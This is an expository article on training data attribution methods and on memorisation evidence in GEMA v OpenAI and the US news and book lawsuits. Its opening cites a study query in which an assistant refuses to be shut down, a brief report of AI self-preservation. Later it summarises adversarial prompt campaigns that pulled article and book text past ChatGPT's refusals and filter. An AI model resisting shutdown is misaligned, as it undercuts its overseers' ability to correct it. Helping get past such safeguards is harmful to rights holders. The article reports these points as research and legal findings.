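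Larger models also drew on documents related in meaning rather than wording. One query was an assistant's refusal to be shut down. The most influential sequences for the smallest model only shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". The most influential sequence for the largest model was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a ship's computer asks its crew why they have to leave.

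Word order had a surprisingly large effect on influence scores. A document that mentioned the first president of the United States and then named George Washington had high influence on a query with the same order. If the name came first, the influence fell almost to zero. A keyword search that ignores word order would not distinguish between the two documents.

High-scoring documents often looked irrelevant when nearly all of their influence came from a handful of tokens. Grosse and colleagues labelled these cases spurious but could not tell whether they were approximation errors or real effects.

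Matlin and colleagues describe a related failure. Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic outputs in a model with 160 million parameters, but removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. EK-FAC had given high scores to toxic passages, but also to common function words and to isolated unusual tokens in harmless text.

### TrackStar on a whole corpus

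Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for two passes over the English part of C4 (160 billion tokens in 365 million documents). They then tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, written as prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with the answer "USA".

The TrackStar team checked whether the ten top-ranked documents included one that states or implies the fact. They also measured how much the documents change the model, using what they called the tail-patch score. To calculate it, they trained the finished model for a single step on each of the ten documents separately, and averaged the resulting changes in the probability of the correct answer.

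TrackStar's main rivals do not use the model at all. BM25, the keyword search that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, gives each word in the query this weight:

weight = log((C − c + 0.5) / (c + 0.5) + 1)

C is the number of documents in the corpus and c is the number that contain the word. If 10,000 of the 365 million documents contained "Carleton" and 20 million contained "country", the weights would be 10.5 and 2.9. A document's score is essentially the sum of the weights of the query words it contains, increased somewhat if those words are repeated and adjusted for the document's length. Gecko, the other rival method, uses vectors to compare texts by meaning.

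The team ran the test twice, first on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, which include an average of 2.5 known supporting sentences per fact, and then on all of C4. The rises in the table are in percentage points.

| Method | Supporting text in top ten, Wikipedia | Rise in answer's probability, Wikipedia | Supporting text in top ten, C4 | Rise in answer's probability, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
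| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding documents that support the answer, but TrackStar's documents changed the model more than twice as much. Even the known supporting sentences from Wikipedia raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52 points. The C4 percentages are approximate because another model classified which documents supported a fact. In a manual check, that model had a false-positive rate of 13% and a false-negative rate of 11%.

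Most of TrackStar's advantage over simpler gradient methods came from scaling the gradients to the same length. On C4, a version without the scaling or the correction in the fourth step often retrieved long, irrelevant documents, and found a supporting document for 1.5% of facts. Adding the scaling raised that share to 39.3%.

Small tests can hide such failures. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it chose among 300 candidates per fact, but only 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates.

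#### Supporting and influential documents

BM25 does well at finding supporting documents because a text that states a fact usually names the people or places involved. A document can also make an answer more probable without stating it. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top document was about a different man called Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopian politics. The second was a comment on a song whose title includes "Addis Ababa" and whose singer is also called Alemayehu. Neither document mentions Shumye, but both could strengthen the link between the name Alemayehu and the city.

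Other influential documents supported an answer indirectly. For a question about the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top document gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. In all, 62% of the retrieved documents contained at least part of the answer's name.

A few results made no sense. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top document was an advertisement for a comedy podcast. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive documents can build up a high score from many weak similarities, especially if the documents from which the model learned the fact no longer have large gradients.

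Supporting and influential documents correspond to the corroborative and contributive sources that Worledge and colleagues distinguish. An author who wants to know whether a corpus contains her article needs a supporting document, which a text search will find more reliably and with far less computation. An influence score is relevant if she wants to know whether the article affected a particular output. TrackStar found supporting documents more often as models became larger and trained for longer, so supporting and influential documents may overlap more in newer models.

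The tail-patch score measures what one more training step on a document would do to the finished model, which is not a direct measure of the document's past influence. A document that the model has already learned thoroughly may score low even if it was influential earlier in training. TrackStar's documents raised the answer's probability by 0.69 points when the model already knew the fact and by 1.42 points when it did not. The score also favours gradient methods over BM25, because they are designed to predict something similar. Chang and colleagues could not run the more direct test of removing documents and retraining, because it would have required too much computation.

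### Facts and reasoning

Influence scores also suggest that models use their training data differently for facts and reasoning. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that answers to factual questions often appear in the most influential documents, while reasoning depends more on documents that demonstrate a method. Matlin and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues that draws a similar contrast between memorised knowledge and generalised reasoning.

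Grosse and colleagues found a related difference between the model's layers. For memorised quotations and simple facts, most of the influence came through the upper layers, while for mathematics and programming it came through the middle ones. All of this evidence comes from small samples. Chang and colleagues point out that Ruis's and Grosse's teams both studied fewer than 100 outputs and searched a much reduced corpus for the text that influenced them.

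If reasoning does draw on many documents, a correct solution to a maths problem may have no single source. A low top score would then be normal, even if the search had missed nothing.

### Training on the output

The influence formula gives the same score if the document and the query change places, because the curvature matrix is symmetric. A tester can therefore train the model on the output and see which documents' losses change, instead of estimating what training on each document does to the output. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, turned this idea into a method with four steps:

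1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy for 10 steps to make the output more probable, and the other for 10 steps to make it less probable. A correction limits changes to parameters that matter for the rest of the training data.
3. Calculate the loss of every training text on both copies.
4. Rank the texts by the size of the difference between the two losses.

The symmetry is exact only for the formula, which describes tiny changes. Ten real training steps make larger changes, so the method assumes that influence remains roughly mutual.

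The team tested the method on two small models with the GPT-2 architecture. They trained one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia summaries and the other on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. For each output, they trained the model for one step on the ten top-ranked texts together and measured how much the output's probability changed, in either direction:

| Method | Change, Wikipedia model | Change, book model |
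|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional optimisation | 77.7% | 355.1% |
| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| Gecko | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Random texts | 8.8% | 50.0% |

TrackStar barely did better than random choice, although it had clearly beaten BM25 on this kind of measure in Chang and colleagues' experiments. The models here were far smaller, the outputs were whole sentences instead of short answers, and the team left out the part of TrackStar's correction that depends on the queries. The measure also counts a text as influential if it makes the output less probable, which may matter too. When only the top text for each output was used, BM25 did best on the Wikipedia model, with a change of 159.1% compared with 133.8% for bidirectional optimisation.

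Berdoz and colleagues also ran a more direct test on four outputs of the book model. They removed the top 20, 50 or 100 texts, at most 0.6% of the training set, and trained a new model. Removing the texts ranked highest by their method raised the loss on the outputs more than removing those ranked highest by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. This is better evidence of cause than a single training step, but four outputs is a very small sample.

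Berdoz and colleagues' method does not need a gradient for each document, but it has to calculate the loss on the entire corpus twice for each output. TrackStar, by contrast, can reuse its index for any number of outputs. Berdoz and colleagues say their method is impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Tracing a trait instead of a text

Some researchers want to trace a general behaviour, such as flattery, and find that ordinary influence scores pick documents with similar wording instead. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query's gradient with the gradient of a concept. They first find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". They then estimate how much each training example strengthens activity in that direction:

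influence(document, concept) = ∇(activity along the concept's direction)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(document)

The team fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. They then removed the examples with the highest influence scores and trained again. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing examples by their Concept Influence scores reduced the "evil" trait more than using ordinary influence functions did, on all four datasets.

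Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds on 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. A simplified version that only measures how strongly each example activates the concept took 57 seconds, and the simplified methods often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence is poorly suited to finding copied text because it is designed to give less weight to wording. Two articles that express the same attitude could score alike even if the model had copied only one of them.

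In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced the training data behind individual parts of a model. They used EK-FAC to find the examples that most influenced induction heads, which are components that help a model repeat patterns from earlier in its prompt. Removing up to 10% of the training examples, chosen by their influence scores, delayed the appearance of these heads in models with up to 160 million parameters. Removing the same number at random had almost no effect. The heads still developed eventually, so the models could also learn to copy from the rest of the data.

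### Tests on memorised text

The experiments with TrackStar, bidirectional optimisation and Concept Influence concern facts, style and behaviour, and do not test whether the methods can trace a memorised passage. *Usable XAI* (2024) comes closer by giving a fine-tuned model the first three sentences of a training text and checking whether EK-FAC ranks that text near the top. But the model's continuation differs from the original, so the experiment does not test attribution of copied text.

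*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) planted copies of maths problems in a model's fine-tuning data, and the model learned to answer most of them correctly. LoGRA, a compressed-gradient method similar to TrackStar, gave 62.1% of the copies scores extreme enough to stand out, compared with about 1% by chance. A method that compares texts by their vectors found more copies, but it found 94.2% of those the model had not memorised and 89.8% of those it had, so it was detecting identical text rather than the effect of training on it.

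## Controlled tests of whether influence scores find the right documents

Researchers can rarely check whether a high influence score is right, because they cannot retrain a large model once for every document. Reading the top-ranked documents helps only a little. A document can share its topic, its format or a single name with an output, and a reader cannot tell which of these produced the score or whether the model learned anything from the document.

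In late 2026, two teams tested influence scores on models whose sources of knowledge they controlled. Researchers at the IT University of Copenhagen removed every sentence with a chosen property from a corpus and retrained the model. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, which the models could have learned only from documents the team had written.

### Removing a pattern and looking for it

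The Copenhagen experiment, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) describe in *Under the Influence*, had four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and split the corpus into sentences that have it and sentences that do not.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property.
3. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
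4. Calculate influence scores for those questions, and count how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences have the property.

The team trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They compared three influence scores with a baseline, BM25 keyword search. The scores were TrackStar, K-FAC (a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC) and GradSim, which measures the cosine between gradients without correcting for curvature. To save computation, they scored a sample of about 5 million training sentences.

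Each grammar question was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The team ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. These are the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Pattern | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, pattern removed | Top ten with pattern, K-FAC | TrackStar | GradSim |
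|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 85.5% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 50.9% | 45.2% | 34.5% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50.4% | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30.3% | 20.1% | 11.9% |

K-FAC was the best influence method on all four patterns, but its precision ranged from 30% to 86%. For "himself" and similar pronouns, BM25, a keyword search, had 100% precision. A keyword search was almost certain to succeed here, because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun and the team had identified the pattern by searching for those pronouns. Even so, most of K-FAC's top sentences for this pattern contained none of those pronouns. BM25 did about as well as K-FAC on the "which" questions and worse on the other two patterns.

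Some of the apparent errors may not be errors. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". The labels were also imperfect. The team's filter found only 62% of the "which" questions in a sample they checked by hand, so some of the top sentences counted as misses probably had the pattern.

However, the scores would do worse on "himself" and "anymore" in ordinary use, because a tester tracing an output does not usually have an incorrect version to compare it with. For these two patterns, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone found considerably fewer sentences with the pattern.

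### Facts about two entities

The team ran the same test on facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They used only facts whose entities occurred together in at least ten training sentences. The main corpus contained 601 such facts, and Wikipedia, on which they trained a separate model, contained 3,221. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that entity was very common.

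Removing these sentences reduced accuracy on the Wikipedia facts surprisingly little, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The retrained model lost 261 facts but gained 158 that the original model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to weaker competition between answers. For example, a model trained without the sentences about Warsaw is less likely to choose Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. But random variation between training runs could also cause gains and losses, and the team trained only one model of each kind, so some of the 261 lost facts may not have depended on the removed sentences.

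For the lost facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences in the main corpus named both entities, and at most 26% did in Wikipedia. This is far better than chance, since hardly any of the 5 million sentences name both entities of a given fact. But most of the top sentences could not have stated the fact. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19% named both entities and 66% named only one. Others contained a phrase such as "capital of" with the wrong entity or none.

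A sentence that names only Paris may still have influenced the answer "Paris", for example by making the name more probable in general. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because the team removed many sentences of both kinds together. Either way, an author looking for the source of a statement would count the sentence as a false positive.

#### Why very short sentences rank too high

In the same test, 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb. One was "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame normalisation, which scales every gradient to the same length so that unusually large ones do not dominate the scores.

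To see how this favours fragments, suppose that each token in a sentence contributes a gradient of length 1, all at right angles to one another. A sentence with n tokens then has a gradient of length √n. Suppose also that the query's gradient points halfway between the directions for "Buenos Aires" and "Argentina", counting each name as one token.

| Training text | Dot product with query | Gradient length | Cosine |
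|---|---|---|---|
| 4-token fragment with one name | 0.71 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 25-token sentence with both names | 1.41 | 5 | 0.28 |

The full sentence scores twice as high as the fragment before normalisation but lower afterwards, because the matching name makes up a larger share of the fragment. The error is systematic, so scoring more documents would not average it out. Datelines, headings and captions that contain the right name would still rank above sentences that state the fact.

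### Invented facts with known sources

A model trained on ordinary text may have learned a fact from sentences that a filter missed. Yu and colleagues avoided this in their CATT benchmark by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts. In one task, each invented function always returns one invented value; f7, for example, always returns v7. Another model wrote between 1 and 50 documents about each function, in styles such as a tutorial or a cheat sheet. The test question, "The output of f7(67) is", used wording that did not appear in any of these documents.

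If 10 documents state a fact, the benchmark measures how many of them are among the 10 highest-ranked. With 50 facts, random ranking would find 2%. EK-FAC found 70% when each fact had one document and 45% when each had 50. Over the same change, TRAK, an older gradient method, fell from 88% to 7%. BM25 found every relevant document because they all contained the function's name.

Redundancy may not explain the whole fall, because the model also saw each document less often when there were more documents per fact. The team kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only four times when there were 50.

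Distractors hurt the results more. For every real document, the team added a line such as "The output of g7(12) is v7", which copies the question's wording but concerns a different function. EK-FAC's average fell from 59% to 6% and TRAK's to zero, while BM25 still found 96%. The model did not learn about f7 from the distractors, but training on them did teach it to write "v7" after that wording, so some of them may have influenced the output.

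#### Scoring tokens instead of documents

Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence was usually in a few tokens of each document, and that averaging over the whole document buried it. They made two changes. One was to calculate gradients from a different loss, the negative log-odds:

negative log-odds = −log(p / (1 − p))

This restores the weight of tokens that the model predicts confidently. The other change was to score each document by the average of its ten highest token scores.

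The team tested two changes to plain gradient dot products, using only the top ten tokens and changing the loss, with 50 documents per fact and distractors. The original method found 1% of the right documents. The first change raised this to 30%, the second to 35%, and both together to 100%. Across six methods and all the settings, the two changes together added between 35 and 72 percentage points.

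Document length was again part of the problem. The distractors were about 12 tokens long and the real documents about 240, so one relevant token counted 20 times as much in a distractor's average as in a real document's. With distractors present and the new loss, EK-FAC found 18% of the right documents when it averaged over all tokens and 99% when it summed over them. TrackStar still found only 13% with the new loss and summing. Yu and colleagues suspect that its normalisation favours short documents, but they did not confirm this.

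The improvements were smaller on a second task, in which the model learned rules for sorting objects into two queues. EK-FAC rose from 19% to 55%, while BM25 again found all the right documents. All the answers in the benchmark are single tokens. Restoring the weight of confident tokens should help with memorised passages, which consist almost entirely of such tokens, but the team did not test this.

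#### The documents that state a fact may matter least

Yu and colleagues also ran a removal test on real facts. They fine-tuned a model with 300 million parameters on 1.56 million short examples, with labels showing which examples state which fact. They then picked 50 facts the model had learned, removed 11,522 examples chosen by each method, and retrained. Models retrained without any removals got 86% of the 50 facts right on average.

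| Examples removed | Share of the fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All those that state the facts | 100% | 9 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 17% | 30 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC with both changes | 28% | 46 |

Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected had more effect than removing every example that stated the facts, even though few of the selected examples stated them. The influence scores had identified examples that the model relied on, but many of these taught a general pattern of answers. Removing the improved EK-FAC's selections also lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts of the same kinds. Some sentences that looked like false positives in the Copenhagen experiment may therefore also have had a real effect.

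### The linear datamodeling score

A more general test asks whether influence scores predict what happens when parts of the training data are missing. It is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), and researchers calculate it like this:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train new models on each subset, and average their outputs for the query.
3. Predict each subset's result by adding up the influence scores of the documents in it.
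4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results, and average it over many queries.

Suppose four documents, A to D, have influence scores of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log probability after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.0 | 1 | −1.0 | 2 |
| A and C | 3.5 | 2 | −0.8 | 1 |
| B and D | 1.0 | 3 | −2.1 | 4 |
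| C and D | 0.5 | 4 | −2.0 | 3 |

The rank correlation is 0.6. Perfect predictions would give 1 and useless ones about 0.

According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), tests of this type typically require retraining hundreds or even thousands of models, which limits the tests to small models. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports the LDS of its compressed-gradient method on the smallest GPT-2. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it reports tail-patch scores, which measure the effect of one extra training step.

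Adding up scores also assumes that documents act independently. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a sum of individual scores can miss the joint effects of examples. Duplicates have this kind of effect. If two documents contain the same passage and either is enough for the model to learn it, the model fails to learn it only when both are removed, and no pair of individual scores can add up to show this.

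#### Retraining is random too

Two models trained on identical data differ, because training starts from random parameters and processes documents in a random order. This noise lowers the LDS even of a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for ordinary correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

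R is the number of models trained on each subset, and λ is the variance between models trained on the same subset divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. Vary and colleagues estimated λ at 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. With five models per subset, a common choice, a perfect method would score 0.96 for GPT-2 and 0.77 for the image classifier. The noise can be estimated from as few as two models per subset, and by correcting for it they matched the accuracy of the standard five-model procedure with two to five times fewer training runs.

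Removing a single document is a much noisier test, because the effect is far smaller while the random variation stays the same. Suppose an output's log probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one document lowers it by 0.005 on average. With R runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

standard error = 0.05 × √(2/R)

To make the effect twice the standard error, a tester would need 800 runs with the document and 800 without it. If the effects of 100 such documents added up, removing them all would lower the log probability by 0.5, and one run with them and one without would probably be enough to detect the drop.

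*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared leave-one-out scores, which come from removing one example and retraining, across different random seeds, data orders and batch sizes. The average correlations were all below 0.15. Whether an influence score agrees with one such retraining run is therefore weak evidence about whether the score is right.

Some researchers have responded by redefining influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats the trained model as random and measures how removing an example changes the distribution of results, including its average and spread. *f-INE* (2025) measures how easily a statistical test could distinguish training runs that included the example from runs that did not. Under either definition, a document's influence is a property of the training procedure, and the model that produced a disputed passage may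 differ from the average.

### Influence scores as evidence about a memorised passage

The Copenhagen experiment and CATT concern grammar, facts and rules, where many documents can contribute to an answer without sharing its wording. Neither gives a false-positive rate for memorised passages. Exact copies of a long passage are easier to recognise, and influence scores did find documents containing the famous quotations that Grosse and colleagues tested. But a ranking always has ten top documents, even when the passage came from only one document or its source is missing from the sample.

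An influence score can't establish that a document was in the training data. A tester can calculate a gradient for any text, including text the model wasn't trained on, and the score estimates what training on that text would do. An unused copy of an article would get the same score as an identical copy from the corpus. The tester has to establish separately that the document was in the training data, from the corpus or from the model's ability to reproduce the text.

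The scores are most useful for choosing which documents to examine. A top-ranked document is a plausible source if it is known to be in the corpus and contains a long, unusual passage from the output, though the matching text is much stronger evidence than the score. If the document shares only a name or topic with the output, the score doesn't justify calling it the source. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on such scores could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

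The tester could also score matched controls of similar length. If many of them scored as high as the suspected document, its score would be weak evidence of where the passage came from. This comparison would reveal the bias towards short texts, but it would not distinguish between copies of the same passage. To show that a particular group of copies caused the output, the tester would still have to train several models without any of them and compare these with several models trained on the full corpus.

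## GEMA v OpenAI: reproduced song lyrics as evidence in court

The first major European ruling on memorised text relied on matching wording, not on a membership test or an influence score. GEMA, the society that licenses music rights in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The songs included "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken", and the models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court*.

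GEMA obtained the lyrics by giving ChatGPT very simple prompts. *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), by GEMA's Swiss counterpart SUISA, reports that the chatbot could output complete lyrics, such as those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". According to PwC's *LG München* (2025), OpenAI replied that a model's parameters reflect what it learned from the whole dataset, and that users cause the outputs.

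The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs. PwC reports that it ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, and concluded that the parameters contained them. A headnote to the official text, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), says more generally that comparing the original work with the output of a simple prompt can establish memorisation. The headnote cites the German rule under which judges decide whether the evidence convinces them. That rule does not require a known error rate.

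The court also held that memorising a text in a model reproduces it under copyright law, because the model fixes the work physically and people can perceive it indirectly, through outputs. It held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs. The prompts were simple, and the models determined the specific content of the outputs, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*.

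The judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, and the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm. Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the appeal as pending.

### Would the finding satisfy a researcher?

A model that has not memorised a song is extremely unlikely to reproduce its complete lyrics by chance. Suppose the song has 150 words without its repeats, and the model has a 50% chance of choosing each word correctly. The chance of getting all 150 right would be about 10⁻⁴⁵. Some of ChatGPT's outputs contained altered lyrics, but small alterations hardly weaken the evidence. If the model could get any five of the 150 words wrong, the chance would still be below 10⁻³⁶.

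An expert should leave out repeated choruses when measuring the match. Once a model has written a chorus, it can copy the repeats from its own output, so they add no evidence of memorisation. Where ChatGPT reproduced only a line or two of a song, the expert would need to report the longest exact match. A match well short of 50 tokens would not meet the usual research standard.

Prompt leakage is a much smaller problem here than in the experiments that gave models detailed summaries of novels. A request that names a song supplies little more than its title, which often recurs in the chorus. The expert also has to check that the chatbot did not look up the lyrics, because text retrieved from the web looks identical to text reproduced from a model's parameters (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining regurgitation*).

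The headnote's method includes no matched controls. A suitable control would ask the same models, in the same words, for lyrics by the same songwriters released after training. Any matches would show how much wording a model can guess from a title and the conventions of pop songs. This would matter a great deal for a single line about love or the night sky, but a complete lyric is already too long for a model to have guessed.

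When a match is long and unusual, it matters little that nobody can calculate a false-positive rate for ordinary text. The court also treated the lyrics as part of the training data, so it did not have to infer this from the outputs. Its comparison does not show which copies of the lyrics the models learned from, but GEMA's claim did not depend on this because it concerned the lyrics themselves, not a particular web page.

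### What the 0.00012% figure counts

Evidence from ordinary chatbot use is central to the US lawsuits against OpenAI. In September 2026, the trade press reported that ChatGPT had reproduced news articles in 0.00012% of conversations. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September in the cases brought by the New York Times and other news publishers. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction:

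24 / 20,000,000 = 0.0000012 = 0.00012%

The published rate is calculated per conversation, and a conversation can contain several outputs. OpenAI (2026) states in its companion brief against book authors that the same logs contain 95 million outputs. Dividing by outputs would give 0.000025%, about a fifth of the published rate.

The publishers' experts also found very low rates. OpenAI lists 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. These rates cover different articles and probably different sets of conversations. At The Intercept's rate, 20 million conversations would contain 0.4 of an instance, so its expert must have searched a larger set.

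The longest verbatim passages that the news experts identified were 29 and 43 words long. For books, OpenAI's expert found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim instances in the 20 million logs, a rate of 0.00007%. Twelve of them had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. Only those two would have counted if the expert had required at least 37 words, or about 50 tokens, so a small change in the matching rule can change the rate several times over.

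A low rate in ordinary use is also weak evidence that a model memorised little, because most users never ask for a news article. If one conversation in 10,000 included such a request, the sample would contain 2,000 of these conversations, and 24 instances would be 1.2% of them.

ChatGPT's safeguards reduce the rate further. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and screens outputs with a Bloom filter, a compact index that can quickly check whether a piece of text is probably on a list. The list here contains training passages that OpenAI's tests had found the models were more likely to reproduce. A memorised passage is still in the model even if the filter keeps it out of the logs.

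#### Tests that tried to extract the articles

Both sides also ran tests designed to make the models reproduce articles. In one study, OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no reproduction in over 68,000 outputs. In another, he used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each outlet, and recovered an average of 2.3% of their content. With so few articles, that average could mean a sentence or so from each, or nearly half of one article and nothing from the rest.

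Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts, including some on unreleased OpenAI models. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of these publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those articles. But the Times alone is suing over about 6 million articles, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and 2.6% of that is 156,000.

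In the authors' case, an expert submitted more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which gave the model a passage from a book and told it to continue. The longest result was 1,899 consecutive words from *A Game of Thrones*, which OpenAI stresses is only 0.62% of the novel. That percentage is relevant to how much of the book a user could obtain. But if the words were not in the prompt, a match this long leaves no reasonable doubt that the model memorised the passage.

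#### Finding the articles in the training data

In the US cases, the plaintiffs can search OpenAI's training data under court supervision, so they do not have to infer from a model's outputs whether a text was included. PPC Land reports that the Times and the Daily News group seek a ruling only on articles for which at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the copy in the training data and the two texts share a run of 16 words. The experts remove quoted material first, so that two reports do not match just because they quote the same speech.

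A 600-word article has 598 three-word sequences, so at least 479 would have to match. A copy with some edits could still meet this threshold, but two independent reports of the same event rarely would. A match is good evidence that the article was in the training data, but not that the model memorised it.

### Why the publishers object to the sample

In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They had originally requested 120 million, and they argue that the smaller sample is unrepresentative for several reasons:

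- OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and compressed tens of billions more in a way that made them unsearchable.
- It replaced about 10% of the conversations selected for the sample. It had deleted more than a million of them, and blamed a processing error for another 731,402.
- The replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved articles from the web.
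- OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, which the court said made it unusable. A later version had fewer, but still hid some of the publishers' names and web domains, which made searching harder.

The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and business accounts, according to Anderson Kill, a law firm.

The replaced conversations alone are unlikely to have changed the rate much. If all 24 instances came from the 18 million conversations OpenAI kept, and the 2 million it replaced had ten times the rate of reproduction, the original sample would have contained about 51 instances, or 0.00025%. That is twice the published rate but still tiny. The deleted and temporary chats are a bigger unknown, because nobody can check whether users who asked for copied articles were more likely to delete the conversation.

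The publishers also complain that OpenAI had a separate set of 78 million conversations, already stripped of personal details, while it told the court that searching its logs would be slow and costly. OpenAI replied that this set was incomplete and unrepresentative, and that it came from the same body of conversations as the sample. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced its filter.

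Copying does not seem to be more frequent in the older logs. PPC Land reports that the experts on both sides identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations, presumably the 20 million plus the 88 million. That rate, 0.00006%, is half the rate for the 20 million alone. The comparison is rough because the experts may have used different rules and searched different parts of the data.

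#### From a rate to a number of copies

A tiny rate can still produce many copies, because

expected copies = number of conversations × rate

OpenAI states that over a billion people use its models. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, a rate of 0.00012% would give 1,200 reproductions a week, or about 62,000 a year. At one conversation a day, the total would be about 440,000 a year. These totals would include only articles from the publishers in the lawsuit.

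The calculation assumes that the sample's rate applies to current models and users, although the sample ends in 2024. The rate is also uncertain because it rests on only 24 instances. Samples of this size could easily contain from about 15 to 36 instances by chance, so the weekly total in the first example could be from about 750 to 1,800.

### When a model contains a copy

The Munich court's second conclusion, that the model itself contains a copy, is more contested than its finding of memorisation. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures it trained on. In July 2026, the Munich court ruled on GEMA's case against the music generator Suno and reached a similar conclusion to the one it had reached about OpenAI's model. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026)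 reports that the court compared Suno's model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in altered form and loses some detail.

Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that US courts have not yet decided this question. They argue that under current law, courts will probably find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. Cooper and Grimmelmann argued more broadly in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it, whether or not the surrounding system lets users extract it.

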